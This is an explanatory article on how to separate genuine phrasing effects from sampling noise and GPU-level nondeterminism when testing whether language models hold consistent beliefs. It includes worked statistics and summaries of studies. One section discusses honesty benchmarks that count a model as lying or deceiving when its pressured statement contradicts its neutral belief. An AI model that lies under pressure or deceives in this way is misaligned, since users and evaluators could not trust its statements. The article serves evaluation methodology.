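# Telling Inconsistent Belief from Sampling Noise in Language Models

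## Two reasons a model's answer can change

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People mostly use one by typing a question and reading the continuation as its answer. Asking the same question twice can produce different answers for two reasons. The question may have been worded differently the second time, and the new wording changed the answer. Or the difference may be due to chance, because the software picks the words of an answer partly at random, and repeating the question exactly could have produced the same change. A researcher who wants to know whether a model holds a stable position, contradicts itself or lies has to tell these causes apart, which requires more than one answer to each wording.

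### From scores to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token on the list, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a toy customer-service system that has only four possible next tokens. After a message about a refund, "look up the order" scores 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score gives 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each result by their sum, 19.13, gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

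The decoder, the part of the software that picks the token, can use these probabilities in two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy system would look up the order in every run. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, one from 0.637 to 0.839 selects the escalation, and higher numbers select the other options. With sampling, the toy system does something other than look up the order in 36% of runs. That share depends on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw.

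The selected token then joins the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. One early draw can therefore change the rest of the answer. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) treats a language model as a probability distribution over whole sequences of tokens. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. He distinguishes this distribution from the act of drawing from it, and most of the confusion about inconsistent models comes from conflating the two. With the same model, input and numerical conditions, the probabilities are the same in every run and only the draw varies.

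A researcher who asks a yes-or-no question usually cares about the answer, not the exact text. "Yes", "Yes, it is" and "I would say so" are different sequences of tokens that give the same answer. The answer distribution is the probability a model gives to each possible answer under one wording and one decoding setting. The probability of "yes" is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that mean "yes", and likewise for "no". Nobody can compute these sums in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different continuations of only twenty tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal calculate. Researchers therefore estimate the distribution by running the prompt many times and counting the answers. Each further independent run of the same prompt with the same settings is a repeat, and the variation among repeats is sampling noise.

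### Model A and model B

A phrasing is one wording of a question, and two phrasings are equivalent if they mean the same thing. A phrasing effect is a difference between a model's answer distributions for two equivalent phrasings. Researchers can only infer a difference between distributions from the model's answers, and one answer to each phrasing is very little evidence.

Two hypothetical models answer two phrasings of the same question, "Is a virus alive?" and "Are viruses living things?" Model A answers yes with 70% probability under both phrasings. Model B always answers yes to the first and no to the second.

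A tester puts each of the two phrasings to each model once. Model A answers yes with probability 0.7 to both phrasings. The probability of yes then no is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the probability of no then yes is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so its answers disagree in 42% of trials. Model B's answers disagree in 100% of trials. Only model B has a phrasing effect, because model A's answers would also disagree 42% of the time if the tester asked it "Is a virus alive?" twice.

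If a tester sees one disagreeing pair and does not know which model produced it, the pair is some evidence for model B, which produces such pairs about 2.4 times as often as model A (1 divided by 0.42). If the two models started out equally likely, the probability of B rises to 70%. If only one case in ten was like B and the rest were like A, it rises from 10% to 21%, and chance remains the better explanation.

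Repeating the questions quickly distinguishes models as different as A and B. If each phrasing is run three times, model B always answers yes to "Is a virus alive?" and no to "Are viruses living things?" Model A produces that pattern less than 1% of the time. With ten runs of each phrasing, it gives ten yeses followed by ten noes about once in six million attempts. Real models will often fall somewhere between A and B, which makes them harder to classify. For example, phrasing strongly affects a model that answers yes 90% of the time under one phrasing and 50% under the other. But if each phrasing is run only once, the model's two answers disagree 50% of the time, not much more often than model A's.

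Some researchers check for sampling noise by repeating identical calls. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that use images of a robot at work to score its progress on a written instruction. The main experiments used a single call for each instruction, so a changed score could have come from the wording or from sampling noise. The researchers therefore made ten identical calls to the same model for each of 300 pairs of robot recording and instruction. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, averaged 0.09 across repeats and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, so most of the instability in those scores came from the wording.

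### A working definition of belief

Whether model A or model B believes anything about viruses depends on what "belief" means. On dispositional theories, believing something means having suitable tendencies to act and react. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus defended versions centred on behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies these and other theories to AI agents and finds that almost all the theories allow such agents to have beliefs.

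In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel adapts the dispositional view to machines. He uses "belief*" for the behavioural pattern alone, leaving open whether the machine is conscious. A language model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently outputs that claim when asked directly, often uses it where it is relevant, and rarely outputs a denial or a statement that it doesn't know. The pattern must also be fairly stable unless new evidence comes in.

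Tests of consistency can use a narrower definition, in which a model has a belief on a question if it has a stable disposition to answer it the same way, however it is worded. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. It also leaves out inference and action, which is a real limitation. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), which also measures belief through question-answering, includes the caveat that such tasks give only a limited view and that consistency found in them may not carry over to other settings.

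On this definition, neither invented model has a belief about viruses, but for different reasons. Model A has no settled answer, however the question is worded. Whether its 70% amounts to a degree of belief is a separate question. Model B has a settled answer to each phrasing, but the answer reverses when the phrasing changes. Schwitzgebel reports that ChatGPT 4.5, a model from early 2025, sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs to waffles, and sometimes refused to choose. He concludes that it probably had no belief* about which was better. That looks right, though either a model like A or a model like B could have produced those answers.

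Some philosophers would object that the working definition of belief is too permissive. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that correct answers alone do not establish belief, because a belief is a state whose correctness depends on whether it is true, and not every internal representation is of that kind. Aboulalaâ's account gives this objection some support, since no term in the training objective refers to the world, and a high probability therefore shows that a text is typical, not that it is correct. The working definition does not answer the objection, because it would count a slogan as a belief if the model repeated it however the question was phrased.

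The idea that a model has beliefs is testable, and something like it seems to have predictive value. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) noted that earlier research had focused mainly on consistency under paraphrase, and added tests of whether a model's answers respect logical entailment. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. This description proved useful for highly capable models, and predictability generally rose with capability.

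### What goes wrong when the two causes are confused

Model B contradicts itself, because two people who ask it the same question in different words will reliably get opposite answers. Model A's yes and no answers are not a contradiction in this sense, since both are samples from a distribution that stays the same when the phrasing changes. Taking a majority vote over 25 repeats makes model A answer yes about 98% of the time under either phrasing, but it doesn't help model B, which already gives the same answer every time for a given phrasing.

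Changing answers are a bigger problem for tests of honesty, because researchers must establish what a model believes before they can call a statement a lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a model as lying when its statement under pressure differs from the belief it expresses without pressure to lie. They ask the same neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief" and do not count the statement as a lie.

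This is a sensible precaution, but sampling noise alone can still produce apparent lies. Model A gives the same answer in all three repeats with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%, and a test that used only the repeats would record that answer as its belief. If pressure then had no effect and model A still answered yes 70% of the time, its statement would differ from its recorded belief on about 12% of all such questions, and each of these would be counted as a lie. The two indirect questions should lower that figure. MASK also uses only verifiable facts, on which answers are probably less evenly split than model A's.

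Model B gives consistent answers however many times a question is repeated in the same phrasing, so repeats don't detect its inconsistency. If the pressured prompt happens to resemble the other phrasing, a change caused by wording can look like dishonesty. MASK's indirect questions offer some protection because they vary the wording. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) relies on repeats. It studies models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist who insists that the Moon landing was a hoax, and labels an answer a lie if it contradicts the model's "default belief", the stance it consistently takes as an ordinary assistant. The paper establishes that stance by drawing five answers to each question at a temperature of 1. Five repeats are stricter than three (model A would give five matching answers only 17% of the time), but repeating one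 phrasing cannot show whether the answer depends on phrasing.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) has a related difficulty. It treats a model's answer to a simple question as its belief, and its answer to a harder, related question as its expression of that belief. If the model answers the simple question correctly and then the harder one wrongly, the pair counts towards a deception score. The paper acknowledges that this direct score cannot separate deliberate deception from random guessing on a question that is too hard for the model.

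A tester can misjudge whether a model has a settled view in two ways. If model A answers yes and then no, the tester may blame a change in wording when the answer would have varied even with the same wording. A tester who asks model B "Is a virus alive?" twenty times and gets yes every time may report a firm conviction, even though the model would answer no to "Are viruses living things?"

Phrasing effects also matter to researchers who change one detail of a prompt to see whether it affects the answer. In *Compared to What?* (2026), 14 such comparisons stood out from sampling noise, but 12 of them no longer stood out when compared with the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. The two tests also differ in their statistics and strictness, so the new baseline may not explain the whole drop.

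### Checking that two phrasings ask the same thing

All of this assumes that the phrasings mean the same thing. "Is it legal to record a phone call?" and "Can you record a phone call?" may not, because a reader may well take the second as a question about what a phone can do. A model can answer no to the legal question and yes to the technical one without contradicting itself. A study that includes such pairs will count differences in meaning as effects of phrasing.

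In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully than most that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. They had a language model paraphrase questions from four sets of factual and mathematical problems, and threw out any paraphrase that shared too many words with the original. A language model then judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program tested whether each version entailed the other. People also reviewed about 1,250 pairs to judge whether the two questions asked exactly the same thing. Agreement was 92 to 98%, depending on the problem set.

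Faghih and colleagues found that a model gave conflicting results on up to 47% of the sets of surviving paraphrases, such as answering one phrasing correctly and another incorrectly. A few paraphrases that changed the meaning could inflate that number somewhat, since one is enough to produce a conflict in a set. But their conclusions held when several judges checked the paraphrases more strictly, so changed meanings are unlikely to explain most of the conflicts. They collected one answer per phrasing and used deterministic decoding so that random sampling would not affect the comparison.

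## Why the same prompt can give different answers

The random draw is the best-known source of sampling noise, and its effect depends on the temperature and two related settings. Even with the draw switched off, identical prompts can give different answers because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

### Temperature

To apply a temperature T, the software divides every token's score by T before it turns the scores into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

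p<sub>i</sub>(T) = p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/T</sup>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of token i at a temperature of 1, and the sum runs over all tokens. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the most probable tokens, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. In the refund example, looking up the order has a probability of 64% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 45% at T = 2. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software usually uses greedy decoding at that setting.

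The rule is simpler when the model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token. The log-odds of yes is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. At temperature 1, it equals the score for yes minus the score for no, and sampling at temperature T divides that difference by T.

Suppose a model answers yes 60% of the time at a temperature (T) of 1, which is odds of 1.5. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to 1.5² = 2.25, a probability of 69%. At T = 0.2 they rise to 1.5⁵ = 7.6, a probability of 88%. Two repeats would disagree 48%, 43% and 21% of the time at these three temperatures, although the model's scores are the same. A low rate of disagreement may therefore reflect the temperature more than the model. Lowering the temperature can also widen the difference between the answers to two phrasings of a question, for instance when one phrasing favors yes and the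 other favors no.

*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) measured how temperature affects answer consistency on a general-knowledge test with four options per question. Each model answered every question ten times at each of three temperatures, and counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine of the ten times. The table gives the share of questions that met this standard.

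| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Average scores show little of this variation. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 64.5% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 61.6% at the highest, and the standard deviation of its score across ten runs was at most 0.4 percentage points. Yet at T = 1 it answered only half of the questions consistently. The larger models appear much more consistent, but Pinhanez and colleagues caution that they are also more likely to have seen the test questions in training. The standard for consistency is also not very strict, since a model that chooses one option 90% of the time would meet it on 74% of attempts.

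### Top-k and top-p

Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. With k set to 2, the refund system can only look up the order (76%) or escalate the case (24%). With p set to 0.9, it can also ask for clarification, but it still cannot deny the request.

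Temperature and top-p settings can hide a minority answer completely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a fairly ordinary combination for its sampled runs, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. If a model gave a one-token "no" with 10% probability at T = 1, this temperature would lower that to about 4%, and top-p would then remove it (assuming temperature is applied first, as is usual). A tester would get "yes" however many times they repeated the prompt.

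### When other text comes before the answer

The log-odds rule fails if the model writes an explanation before its answer, because temperature acts on each token and not on the final answer. Suppose a model is asked whether a virus is alive, and it begins its explanation with reproduction 60% of the time and metabolism 40%. After reproduction it answers yes 60% of the time, and after metabolism it always answers no. At T = 1 the probability of yes is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

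The rule would predict that the 36% probability of yes falls to 5% at T = 0.2. But if each choice is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the probability of starting with reproduction and the probability of then concluding yes to 88% each. The overall probability of yes rises to 78%, making it the majority answer, and greedy decoding always produces yes. For explained answers, a tester has to measure the answer distribution at the setting of interest, because it can't easily be calculated from results at another temperature.

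### Why temperature zero is not always repeatable

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, found that the same prompt often produced different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

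The models' final answers varied much less than the full text of their responses. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions in a navigation task, but produced ten identical texts on only 46%. On college mathematics, the figures were 50% and zero. These models are now old, and Atil and colleagues' program for extracting answers relied on many hard-coded rules, so some of the disagreements may be extraction errors. They could not inspect the hosted services they used, but when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own graphics processors (GPUs) without the usual speed optimisations, its output was the same every time, which suggests that the serving software caused the variation.

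The underlying problem is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from a huge number of such additions.

Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of additions between runs of the same prompt to the GPU's parallel threads, whose scheduling can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, disputes this common explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. The article instead attributes the changes to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. GPU routines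 called kernels do the arithmetic, and they divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a model's scores. A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the rest of the batch. Yuan and colleagues' experiments are compatible with this account because they varied the batch size and the hardware between runs.

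Such small differences usually don't affect greedy decoding, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. After that token, the two texts can diverge further.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. The test used only one prompt, and both birthplaces are correct.

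In a larger test reported in *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding and varied only how many problems the server handled at once. Across three levels of load, the text changed on 60% of problems for a Qwen model and 37% for Llama 3.1 70B, while the final answer changed on 2.5% and 1.2%, respectively. A phrasing effect on a third of the questions would stand out clearly against these low rates, but an effect on 2% of them would not.

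The number format also affects how much a model's answers vary. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on five mathematics and coding benchmarks under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, with the more precise 32-bit format FP32. BF16 is common because it saves memory, but it keeps only 7 bits for a number's significant digits, compared with 10 for FP16 and 23 for FP32. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes at length before answering, the greedy outputs differed across the combinations on more than 90% of 500 mathematics problems with BF16 and on 2.2% with FP32. On a set of 30 harder problems, the standard deviation of that model's accuracy across the combinations was 9.15 percentage points with BF16 and zero with FP32. The ordinary models varied much less.

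Yuan and colleagues also argue that rounding makes sampled evaluations less stable, but their evidence for this is weaker. They tested the same model on the same 30 problems in six configurations, averaging accuracy over 16 or 64 sampled runs in each. With BF16, the standard deviation of these averages across configurations was 1.7 percentage points for 16 runs and 0.4 for 64. With FP32, it was 1.2 and 0.7. If the model solved each problem either 10% or 90% of the time, independent random draws alone would produce standard deviations of about 1.4 and 0.7. Rounding may contribute to the variation, but sampling alone could explain these figures.

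### Deterministic serving and its cost

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes meant to keep the batch from affecting the output. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these modes work. It calls inference deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always give identical scores and tokens, whatever else the server is doing. The tests varied the batch, how the server splits up a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier computation.

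On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons with both attention kernels that Qin and colleagues tried. SGLang's mode passed them all with one kernel and failed many with the other. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs had mismatches in every test category with either kernel. Qin and colleagues compared complete sets of scores down to the last bit, which is stricter than comparing answers, and many of these mismatches may never change a token. Still, testers who need exact repeatability should check it on their own model rather than rely on the mode's name. Vosti, Qin and colleagues' own program, passed every comparison on seven models but was slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

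The deterministic modes are also slow. In the original demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that took 26 seconds with standard vLLM took 55 seconds with batch-invariant kernels, or 42 after some improvement. Xin and colleagues found that the current modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as standard serving, with the highest figures on overloaded servers. These modes can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that needed deterministic output to a batch of ten ordinary ones cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggests that this may be why providers had largely kept such modes for debugging and verification.

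Faster methods are appearing. Detent, the system built by Xin and colleagues, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard serving. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a controlled size and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference. Using FP32 for everything is another option, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and running time of BF16. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a fix that brings the outputs of different number formats closer together and adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches, but does not guarantee identical texts.

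Deterministic serving makes a greedy answer repeatable, but that doesn't show that the model strongly favors it. If two answers are nearly equally likely, a deterministic server will pick the same one every time, and a server with a different configuration may always pick the other. Detent, for example, sometimes produced different greedy text when Xin and colleagues tuned it differently.

### Running independent repeats

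Repeats measure sampling noise only if each run is independent, so every repeat needs a fresh context. If a tester asks the question again in the same conversation, the model's input includes its first answer. Memory features and live search results can also change the input without the tester noticing. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the complete context that the software builds, including retrieved documents and the list of available tools, and reusing it for each run.

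The tester also has to turn off response caching, in which the software stores an answer and returns a copy when the same prompt arrives again. Twenty copies of one answer would look like perfect consistency. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models in their experiments partly because such a cache might have affected the results. Prefix caching reuses only the computation for the beginning of a prompt, so the model still generates a new answer, although the reuse can alter the rounding.

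Repeated samples of a prompt need different seeds. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so on a deterministic server ten runs with the same seed give the same answer ten times. On an ordinary server, rounding may make the answers differ, but the runs still share the same random numbers and are not independent. A fixed seed is useful for reproducing a particular answer but doesn't guarantee it. In SGLang's deterministic mode, Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

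The model version has to stay the same throughout, which on a hosted service means choosing a dated version where the provider offers one. It also helps to mix the repeats of different phrasings in random order. If a tester runs all the repeats of one phrasing on Monday and all those of another on Tuesday, an update or a change in server load could look like a phrasing effect.

The tester should record the full prompt, the model version, the date, the temperature, top-p, top-k, the seeds and the limit on answer length. Testers who run the model on their own hardware can also record the serving software, number format, GPU type and count, and batch size. Users of a hosted service usually cannot see those details, but they can spread their repeats over several hours, because a single burst may capture the server under only one level of load.

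## Comparing answers within and across phrasings

By repeating each of two phrasings independently, a tester can measure how often answers to different phrasings disagree and how often answers to the same phrasing disagree. The second rate is the noise floor. Subtracting it from the first gives the excess disagreement, which is zero if the two phrasings have the same answer distribution and positive otherwise.

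### Deriving excess disagreement

Let p<sub>1</sub>(a) be the probability of answer a under phrasing 1, and p<sub>2</sub>(a) its probability under phrasing 2. Two repeats of phrasing 1 both give answer a with probability p<sub>1</sub>(a)². Adding this up over all possible answers gives the probability that the two repeats agree, so the within-phrasing disagreement is

W<sub>1</sub> = 1 − Σ<sub>a</sub> p<sub>1</sub>(a)²

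and W<sub>2</sub> has the same form. If the tester instead takes one answer to each phrasing, both are a with probability p<sub>1</sub>(a) × p<sub>2</sub>(a). The across-phrasing disagreement is therefore

D = 1 − Σ<sub>a</sub> p<sub>1</sub>(a) p<sub>2</sub>(a)

The noise floor for the question is the average of W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub>. When it is subtracted from D, the ones cancel and the remaining terms form a square:

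D − (W<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>)/2 = ½ Σ<sub>a</sub> (p<sub>1</sub>(a) − p<sub>2</sub>(a))²

A sum of squares is never negative, and it is zero only if every answer has the same probability under both phrasings. For a yes-or-no question, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, so the two squares are equal and the excess is (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)², where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are now the probabilities of "yes" under the first and second phrasings.

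Suppose a model answers yes 80% of the time to "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" and 40% of the time to "Does a hot dog count as a sandwich?" Answers to the two phrasings disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. Repeats of the first phrasing disagree 32% of the time and repeats of the second 48%, so the noise floor is their average, 40%. The excess is 16 percentage points, which is the square of the 0.4 difference between the two yes rates. Most of the disagreement between the phrasings is sampling noise, even though the rewording halved the rate of yes answers.

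The tester has to repeat both phrasings. If only the first hot dog question were repeated, the excess would appear to be 56 − 32 = 24 points, and if only the second were repeated, it would appear to be 56 − 48 = 8 points. The apparent excess can even be negative. If a model says yes 90% of the time under one phrasing and 60% under the other, its answers disagree 42% of the time across phrasings but 48% of the time between repeats of the second.

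Moderate phrasing effects look small in the excess because it is a square. A shift of 20 points in the probability of yes adds only 4 points of disagreement, and a shift of 10 points adds 1. A model that moves from 60% yes to 40% yes has reversed its majority answer, but its disagreement rises only from a noise floor of 48% to 52%. For yes-or-no questions, the square root of the excess gives the size of the shift in probability, which is easier to interpret.

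### Other distances between answer distributions

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between the two probabilities of yes, which is 40 percentage points for the hot dog questions.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If m(a) is the average of p<sub>1</sub>(a) and p<sub>2</sub>(a), then

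JSD = ½ Σ<sub>a</sub> p<sub>1</sub>(a) log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>1</sub>(a)/m(a)) + ½ Σ<sub>a</sub> p<sub>2</sub>(a) log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>2</sub>(a)/m(a))

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The sums use the average distribution because comparing p<sub>1</sub> with p<sub>2</sub> directly would give an infinite result whenever phrasing 1 sometimes produced an answer that phrasing 2 never did. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and both range from 0 to 1. For the hot dog questions, the divergence is 0.12 and the distance is 0.35.

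Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive to rare answers than total variation distance or excess disagreement. A shift from 0% to 10% yes and a shift from 45% to 55% have the same total variation distance and the same excess disagreement, but their Jensen-Shannon divergences are 0.052 and 0.007. Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore a good choice for a tester who wants to know whether a rewording produces an answer the model otherwise never gives.

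*Compared to What?* recommends such distances over the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes. If the probability of yes falls from 95% to 85%, yes remains the most probable answer, so a flip rate based on the most probable answer misses the change. Sampling one answer to each phrasing hardly helps, because the answers would disagree 18.5% of the time against a noise floor of 17.5%. The paper takes the probabilities of the answer options directly from the model and finds that distances computed for each question detect effects far better than flip rates. This works only if the software provides those probabilities and the model answers without first writing an explanation.

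The paper's main baseline is the effect of an ordinary paraphrase, which does not isolate sampling noise. To find out whether the paraphrase itself matters, a tester needs to repeat the unchanged prompt, which the paper does as an additional check on one set of medical prompts.

### Why small samples exaggerate the difference

Most testers have to estimate the probabilities from repeats. The obvious method, called a plug-in estimate, puts the observed shares of answers into the formula in place of the true probabilities. This estimate is too high on average when the two distributions are close or identical.

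Suppose a model answers yes 70% of the time under both phrasings, so the true distance is zero. With ten repeats of each phrasing, the two counts of yes match in only 19% of experiments, and the average gap between the observed rates is 16 percentage points. Either phrasing is equally likely to get more yes answers, but total variation counts every gap as positive, so the errors don't cancel. With 100 repeats of each phrasing, the average gap is still about 5 points. The plug-in Jensen-Shannon divergence is also biased upward, averaging about 0.04 with ten repeats. The bias tends to grow with the number of possible answers.

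A tester can estimate this bias by running two separate batches of repeats with the same phrasing and calculating the distance between them. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) applies a similar idea to free text. It compares how similar a model's responses to the original prompt are to each other with how similar they are to its responses to an altered prompt.

For the squared distance there is an exact correction. If p̂<sub>1</sub> and p̂<sub>2</sub> are the observed rates of yes in n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> repeats, the average value of (p̂<sub>1</sub> − p̂<sub>2</sub>)² is

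(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)² + p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/n<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/n<sub>2</sub>

The last two terms are the bias. In the example with 70% under both phrasings and ten repeats each, they total 4.2 points of apparent excess disagreement. Subtracting p̂<sub>1</sub>(1 − p̂<sub>1</sub>)/(n<sub>1</sub> − 1) and p̂<sub>2</sub>(1 − p̂<sub>2</sub>)/(n<sub>2</sub> − 1) from the observed squared gap removes the bias.

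Counting pairs gives the same result and works for any number of possible answers. The tester forms every pair made of one answer to each phrasing and finds the share that disagree, then does the same for every pair of different repeats within each phrasing. Pairing a repeat with itself would make the noise floor too low, because that pair always agrees. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) applies this kind of count to single answers from V different versions of a prompt. If n<sub>a</sub> versions produce answer a, the probability that two different versions agree is Σ<sub>a</sub> n<sub>a</sub>(n<sub>a</sub> − 1) / (V(V − 1)). For repeats of one phrasing, the same formula gives 1 minus the within-phrasing disagreement.

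Suppose the tester asks each hot dog question ten times and gets eight yeses to the first and four to the second. Of the 100 pairs of answers across phrasings, 56 disagree. Each phrasing also has 45 pairs of repeated answers, and 16 of these disagree for the first phrasing and 24 for the second, an average of 44%. The corrected excess is the difference between 56% and 44%, or about 12 points, compared with 16 from the plug-in estimate.

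With seven yeses to each phrasing, the corrected excess would be −5 points. The true excess cannot be negative, but an unbiased estimate must sometimes fall below zero, or it could not average zero when there is no effect. A tester who averages over many questions should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros brings the bias back. For a single question, the corrected estimate is still very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 6 points in the 70% example, so an estimate of 12 points needs a significance test before anyone relies on it.

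### Subtracting noise in practice

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured excess disagreement in language models that judge other models' output. The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks, such as deciding whether a statement is true or rating a summary's coherence from one to five. Each of 25 judges received every item twice under each of two differently worded instructions. In one pair, the first instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second asked whether it was "accurate". Two calls per wording give little information about any single item, but they are enough to estimate an average over hundreds of items.

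The table gives results for the coherence task, converted from the paper's agreement rates. The last column is the excess disagreement in percentage points.

| Judge | Disagreement between wordings | Noise floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3-8b | 33.2% | 0.0% | 33.2 |
| mistral-medium | 10.8% | 2.2% | 8.6 |
| qwen3-8b | 44.0% | 27.2% | 16.8 |
| deepseek-v4-flash-ds | 37.2% | 37.0% | 0.2 |

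The DeepSeek model's answers disagreed across phrasings more often than the Llama model's, but they disagreed almost as often when the wording stayed the same, whereas the Llama model's never did. Raw disagreement across phrasings can therefore overstate the DeepSeek model's sensitivity to wording. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between its two disagreement rates runs from about −6 to +6 points, so wording may still have a modest effect on its answers.

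Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results for judges that disagree with themselves on more than 10% of items, which excludes the last two rows. They argue that a noisy judge already disagrees with itself so often that a change of wording can add little disagreement, so noise can be mistaken for stability. The algebra partly supports them. Excess disagreement correctly measures the difference between two distributions at any noise level, but two nearly evenly split yes-or-no distributions cannot differ by much. A reversal from 60% yes to 40% yes adds only 4 points, and a less random decoding setting could make the same reversal much larger. In a discarded pilot, a wrong decoding parameter raised the judge's disagreement with itself to 13.6%, and the effect of wording disappeared.

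Among the judges that met this standard, the excess averaged 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Including the noisy judges lowered the coherence figure to 15.8 and changed the others by half a point or less. These figures rest on the assumption that the instructions were equivalent. Automated checks confirmed that both versions allowed the same answers and that neither reversed the question, but no independent reviewer compared their meanings.

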